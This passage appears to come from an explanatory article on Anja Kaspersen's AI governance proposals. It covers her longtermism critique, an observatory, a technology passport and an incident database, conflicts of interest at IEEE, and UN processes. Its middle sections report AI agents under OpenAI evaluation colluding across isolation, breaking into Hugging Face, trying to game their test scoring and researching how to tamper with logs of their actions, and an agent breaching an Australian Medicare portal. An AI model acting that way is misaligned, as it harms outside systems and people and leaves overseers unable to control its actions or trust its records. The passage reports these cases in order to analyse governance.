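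They did not deny that future people matter, and said that many of their friends and colleagues shared MacAskill's concerns. But they asked how much people today should give up, and who gets to decide. They argued that it would be absurd to spend a quarter of all human resources on stopping asteroids, though spending something makes sense. Money for future pandemics can't also pay to treat today's diseases, and the benefits to people alive now are much more certain.

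The political part of the argument, the Trojan horse, concerns a hypothetical billionaire who has invested in a technology that does harm now and might wipe out humanity later. Regulating the present harm would cut into profits, so the billionaire promotes thinkers who worry about extinction, hoping the public will believe someone is dealing with the "really big" threat and put up with the smaller ones.

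Kaspersen and Wallach wrote that institutes studying existential risk got much of their funding from the same billionaires who were building AI, while research on harmful present-day uses was hard or impossible to fund. They gave no figures and named no institute. Because of this funding pattern, they were alarmed to find longtermist language in *Our Common Agenda*, a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, although they did not accuse Guterres of serving the billionaires' interests.

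They also regarded longtermism as a form of utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most good. They thought its supporters were using attractive slogans to get around objections that philosophers had been making for centuries.

Supporters of effective altruism, the movement that longtermism grew out of, replied that caring about the future does not require neglecting the present. They said MacAskill wants more attention for a neglected problem and has never said it should be the only priority. They also argued that the UN can work on development that helps people now and later, and that people don't have to be utilitarians to care about future generations.

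This reply deals well with the asteroid example, since MacAskill proposed nothing like it. Plant (2023) gives the reply some support in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a largely critical review. Plant observes that people already have good reasons to prevent pandemics and wars, and doubts that short-term and long-term priorities would differ much in practice.

The reply is only partly convincing on utilitarianism. A person can care about the future without being a utilitarian, but MacAskill's own case relies on the view that adding happy people makes the world better. Many philosophers reject that view, and by Plant's count, MacAskill defends it in about four pages.

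Kaspersen and Wallach have the stronger argument on budgets. A UN agency can spend a dollar only once, so saying that both causes are worthwhile doesn't answer them. Their question about how much to sacrifice is very close to Plant's complaint that MacAskill neither defines a "key priority" nor compares longtermism with rivals such as global poverty.

The reply also doesn't address the charge about billionaires, but that charge has its own problems. A danger can be real even if someone funds research on it for selfish reasons. Kaspersen and Wallach themselves reported that MacAskill had also suggested regulating or even slowing down some kinds of AI worldwide, which the billionaire in their story would hardly want to fund.

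### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms slightly lower, at the edge of statistical significance, but this effect disappeared in the third, larger experiment.

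Participants in every group worried more about present harms than about extinction, with job losses and misinformation among their main concerns. This also fits poorly with the idea of "social silences", because job losses were hardly a taboo subject by 2024, when Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments.

But Kaspersen and Wallach were mainly concerned with funders, companies and the UN, and reading five headlines tells us little about how those behave. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions and found the distraction argument "largely unsupported". For example, American politicians were still acting on deepfakes and bias, and AI ethics organisations were still getting funding. They also argued that frightening the public would be a strange risk for companies to take, since frightened people tend to want more regulation.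 They accepted that there could be some trade-offs. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the source is not neutral. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding and regulators as an open question, which seems right.

A different problem is that a "far-horizon" risk may not stay far away. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to learn how the test was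 scored so that they could cheat, and many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. They also researched how to tamper with the records of their own actions.

METR is an independent evaluator, but its investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said it disclosed any important removals there. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

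OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A regulator who had followed the 2021 essay and treated loss of control as hypothetical would have been badly prepared for this. Kaspersen and Wallach weren't entirely unprepared, however. In the same essay, they listed safe interruption of AI systems among the questions that decision-makers were neglecting, and complained that innovation happened in "small, secretive, and private spaces".

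The break-in also complicates Kaspersen's phrase "human all the way". People set the flawed tasks and left open the channel the agents used to communicate, so people are responsible. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

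## What international institutions for AI has she proposed?

In January 2023, Kaspersen and Wallach called for a reset of AI governance but gave few details. By July they had a more concrete proposal, a joint Carnegie Council and IEEE plan for several international bodies. That autumn, Kaspersen wrote a paper of her own on what to do before states agree on a treaty.

### The five-part framework

The plan grew out of two expert workshops in June 2023. UNESCO hosted one in Paris, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, hosted the other in Geneva. Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) lists 24 participants, including Kaspersen, Wallach and the head of ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, but says that taking part did not mean endorsing the result. The framework has five parts:

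1. A neutral technical organisation would work out which laws, standards and practices have the widest acceptance around the world.
2. A Global AI Observatory (GAIO) would publish standardised reports on AI systems, as close to real time as possible, and an annual report on the state of AI.
3. A normative body, which promotes shared rules, would have limited enforcement powers. UN agencies could develop it with support from technical organisations "such as IEEE".
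4. Independent assessors would carry out conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or process meets a stated standard. Companies that develop AI systems, or the tools for assessing them, could not do this job.
5. Engineers would develop software and hardware for auditing AI systems, and everyone could use these tools for free.

The observatory would keep four registries. One would record harmful incidents, and another would list new and expected uses of AI so that regulators could prepare for them. A third would hold the history of each system, including its tests, its updates and the experience of countries that had used it. A health ministry that can't afford its own testing could use it to look up how a diagnostic system had performed elsewhere. The fourth would record where data, code and models came from.

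Companies would advise on what was feasible and help build the tools, but they would have no final say over the rules, their enforcement or who gets the tools. This limit fits Kaspersen and Wallach's complaints about corporate power, but it will be hard to maintain because the companies hold most of the information the registries need. The framework's drafters admitted that it "begs countless questions", such as how to keep the bodies neutral and who would settle disputes.

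### The observatory and soft law

In Carnegie Council's *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023), Wallach and Kaspersen called for creating the observatory immediately and accepted that the normative body might take longer.

The fullest case for a global AI observatory came from Geoff Mulgan of University College London and five co-authors, not from Kaspersen. She and Wallach included their paper, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory*, in Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), a submission to the UN's technology envoy. Mulgan and his co-authors argued that governments can't sensibly regulate what they don't understand, and that companies deliberately keep much of the important work secret. They proposed registries, an annual report, expert groups on subjects such as jobs and health care, and model laws that countries could adapt,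 but would leave the decisions to governments.

Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, although they said an AI body would have to work much faster. A bigger problem is that scientists can't see the results of a company's private AI tests unless somebody discloses them, whereas they can measure the temperature without an oil company's permission. Mulgan and his co-authors offered partial solutions, including rules for outside access to models and rewards for whistleblowers.

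Wallach, the AI governance researcher Anka Reuel and Kaspersen argued in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that only the normative body needs a treaty. The other parts could begin under soft law, meaning standards, principles and codes that are not legally binding. They preferred a treaty, but thought governments were acting too slowly to wait for one.

Their example of soft law that led to something stronger was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding when the UN adopted it in 1948. It shows that soft law can lead to binding law, but the two main treaties based on the declaration took effect only in 1976, a discouraging delay for people who think AI governance is urgent.

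### Governance middleware

Kaspersen was the sole author of Carnegie Council's *"Middleware" and Modalities for the International Governance of AI* (2023). Middleware is software that helps different systems work together, and she wanted interim bodies and tools to do the same for AI rules, which vary from country to country. If they vary too much, companies can go "forum shopping" by moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

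She still wanted binding global regulation, with monitoring, verification and, where necessary, enforcement. But she worried that an overambitious plan would fail, and that a cautious one would never get beyond admirable objectives. Interim steps could be useful straight away and become part of a treaty later. Existing organisations could take on some of them, and no single body would have to run them all.

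She listed 17 steps, in no order of importance. Some are fairly conventional, such as teaching people about AI and publishing model policies. These are the main ones:

- A technology passport would follow an AI system through its life. Experts would add a "stamp" after checking the system against set criteria, for example when it took in new data, connected to other systems or acquired a new purpose. A hospital could see that experts had checked a diagnostic system for use on adults but not on children.
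- An incident database would take both anonymous and named reports of significant incidents. The body running it would need enough technical skill to assess the claims.
- A declaration portal would require governments and companies to disclose what AI they were developing and using. Kaspersen took this from arms control.
- A standards repository would be a free guide to existing AI standards, showing where they differ, whether they need updating and where there are conflicts of interest. A university might host it. Some of the standards themselves could remain proprietary.
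- An assembly, modelled on the meetings of states that belong to a treaty, could agree to ban or restrict dangerous uses of AI even without a treaty.

The passport is the most distinctive of these proposals. In the July framework it belonged to the normative body, the only part that Wallach and colleagues thought needed a treaty, but by the autumn Kaspersen had made it an interim step. Without a treaty, a country can ignore another country's stamps, and a company that fails a check can sell its product anyway. The passport could still work if large buyers, such as health services, insisted on it. Those buyers would have to decide which updates need a new stamp, because companies change their models often.

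The assembly looks harder. States that meet under a treaty have already accepted obligations and know roughly what they will discuss. Without a treaty, states would first have to agree on what to discuss, and the Conference on Disarmament usually gets stuck at that step.

Kaspersen also proposed a council at which global technology firms would meet every quarter to share what they had learned about governance. She thought this would help prevent "undue concentration of power". But regular access to policymaking is a form of power, so the council could easily do the opposite, depending largely on who else attended.

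### What would these steps have done about the Medicare breach?

A 2026 case is a good test of the incident database and the declaration portal. Kaspersen's paper came out nearly three years earlier, so the case is an illustration and not part of her argument.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports and OpenAI's own account, gives the later dates. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old agent activity after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. Officials read the email the next day, alerted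 the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a UN speech and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

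The government therefore heard about the break-in 84 days after it happened. For about eight weeks OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and for nearly four weeks it knew but didn't tell Australia.

An incident database could have helped only with those last four weeks. OpenAI could have filed a report in August with the details Mulgan and his co-authors wanted in every report, such as the system's purpose and how the company had trained and tested it. The people running the database could then have contacted the right Australian agency, which would have been better than an email to a public inbox.

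But Kaspersen wrote about lowering the barriers to reporting and increasing the incentives, which falls short of a duty to report. A company could still have chosen to finish its investigation first. Australia couldn't have filed the report itself, because it learned of the breach from OpenAI. Anonymous reporting might have helped more, since an employee who knew in August could have used it, but one person would have had to take a risk.

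The declaration portal would have collected information before anything went wrong. OpenAI would presumably have had to disclose, if it knew, that it was training and testing agents that could break into other people's computers. The Australian government might then have checked its public websites more carefully. But the declaration wouldn't have identified the Medicare portal as a target, and OpenAI couldn't have declared a breach it hadn't noticed. Kaspersen wrote that the portal would "require" disclosure but didn't explain who could punish a company for leaving something out.

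A legal duty to report breaches would fix part of this. If OpenAI had had to report within three days of discovering the breach, Australia would have known in August, still two months after the break-in. To shorten the delay before discovery, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice what they are doing.

### Her work at IEEE, and whether it is a conflict of interest

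Kaspersen's proposals rely heavily on technical standards, which are agreed rules for how to do something or what a product must achieve. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. IEEE has more than 100 related to AI (IEEE, 2025). Its 7000 series covers subjects such as transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias, and its CertifAIEd programme credentials assessors and certifies products on similar criteria. Kaspersen is a director at IEEE and also co-founded an IEEE programme on AI and life sciences, according to her World Economic Forum profile.

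She explained the thinking behind such standards on a Geneva panel in July 2025, recorded in Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025). She said trust is how institutions and societies deal with uncertainty, "not a property of machines". She complained that broad slogans hide separate problems, each of which needs its own tests and lines of accountability. For example, a system may be robust under stress and still be unfair. IEEE therefore tries to turn values into narrow properties that people can verify. She described this as how ethics become operational, a remark that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also quotes.

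This is a better answer to ethics washing than the one she and Wallach gave in 2021, because a company can fail a specific test. But tests only cover what their designers thought of. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the same panel, said that nobody knows how to test for bugs they haven't seen before. Kaspersen's partial answer was that verification must be ongoing. That year she and Ole-Martin Martinsen of Norway's foreign ministry made a similar point about governance in general, in a session proposal to the Internet Governance Forum (2025).

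The obvious concern is that IEEE helped draft a framework that gives IEEE a role. Mulgan and his co-authors also wanted the observatory to have formal links with IEEE, and Kaspersen wanted "credible professional technical organizations", a description that fits her employer, IEEE, to help run global certification.

The framework discloses IEEE's involvement, and Wallach and colleagues addressed part of the concern. They acknowledged that industry and governments dominate the writing of standards and that civil society has little say. They argued that IEEE is better protected because its committees consist of individual experts, not state representatives, and its balloting system makes it harder for vested interests to take over. This is only partly reassuring, because individual experts can work for companies with a stake in the standards. IEEE Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards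 Committee (C/AISC) lists members from Alibaba and Huawei alongside academics and people with no stated company.

The rule against developers assessing themselves helps, but it doesn't solve this problem. It would stop OpenAI from certifying its own model, and it also excludes companies that make assessment tools. IEEE does something similar to those companies when it writes a standard and then runs a certification programme. The rule might not apply to IEEE, because it is not a company in the ordinary sense, but the reason for the rule still applies.

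A worse conflict of interest would arise if IEEE helped the neutral technical organisation decide which standards the world should use, because IEEE would be judging its own work against its competitors'. The framework neither gives IEEE that job nor rules it out. None of this is evidence that Kaspersen designed the proposals to benefit IEEE, and any such system would need people who know how to write standards. A rule against standards bodies ranking or certifying their own work would address most of the concern.

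### Would rival powers accept such bodies?

The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and neither has much reason to tell the other what it is building. The American government is also sceptical of regulation. In Digital Watch's *How to make AI governance fit for purpose?* (2025), the US official Jennifer Bachus argued that too much regulation could stifle innovation and damage American leadership.

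Kaspersen anticipated some of this in her middleware paper, accepting that national security would weigh heavily and that some steps might require concessions on intellectual property. Her answer was to emphasise what every country gains from international stability and to begin with steps that don't need a treaty. Mulgan and his co-authors added that no country benefits from out-of-control AI, and that countries could adopt different policies based on the same facts.

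This works well for the standards repository, which requires very little of anyone, but badly for the declaration portal, because two governments can both want stability while each hopes the other will disclose more. Even a treaty doesn't guarantee disclosure, as the missing forms under the Biological Weapons Convention show. Kaspersen also left open who would settle disputes, asking whether the International Court of Justice or a new judicial body might do it.

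She was probably right not to put everything in one agency. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns the UN against creating a broad AI agency without a specific mandate, and suggests that the UN has more to offer on technical standards and ethics.

Kaspersen has since taken part in a UN process with the same difficulty. In 2024 the General Assembly asked for a working group on data governance made up of 27 states and 27 other members. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, lists her as one of four members from the technical community. Its *List of Participants* (2025) includes her for the September 2025 meeting.

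Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* describes the early disputes. At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States said data governance should stay at the national level and that the group should share information instead of formulating universal principles. It also wanted to require consensus even for summaries of disagreements. In July the members agreed that the chair could record unresolved disagreements in a note, which at least lets the group finish a report.

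The working group's work plan ran to a sixth meeting in April 2026. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists an eighth, on 4 and 5 November 2026, as part of the same effort to prepare a progress report. One of the group's four areas is making national data systems work together, which resembles a step in Kaspersen's middleware paper. But the UN agreement that created the group set that topic, so her membership doesn't show that she put it on the agenda.

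### What exists now

The UN has since created bodies that do parts of what Kaspersen and her colleagues proposed. Its 40-member scientific panel of AI experts published a report before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to ITU. The panel is closest to the observatory, because it gives governments an independent assessment of the evidence. But it isn't responsible for keeping registries of incidents and systems, so it wouldn't have helped Australia.

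The Global Dialogue resembles Kaspersen's proposed assembly but is less ambitious. Richardson, who attended, says in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2* that about 100 countries were there. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing problems and solutions, whereas Kaspersen's assembly was supposed to agree on bans and restrictions.

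In 2023, Kaspersen proposed a central repository of references to AI standards and suggested that a university host it. The closest match is the International AI Standards Exchange of July 2025, a central repository of AI standards. It is less independent than the repository she suggested, because IEEE is a partner in it. Kaspersen also wanted her repository to expose conflicts of interest, but IEEE's announcement of the Exchange mentions only making standards easier to find and use.

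Wallach and colleagues reported that the framework went to a UN inter-agency council on AI and to ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2023, and the submission to the technology envoy followed in September. UN officials therefore had the chance to read it, but this does not show that they acted on it.

Similar ideas were also common at the time. Klein and Patrick (2024) note that in spring 2023 OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Carnegie Council noted in the framework itself that Guterres had already suggested a high-level panel to consider similar oversight of AI. IEEE credits the Exchange to a 2024 report by the UN's AI advisory body and mentions neither the framework nor Kaspersen, although it had good reason to publicize its own part. A UN document citing the framework, or an official crediting it,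 would be much better evidence of influence.
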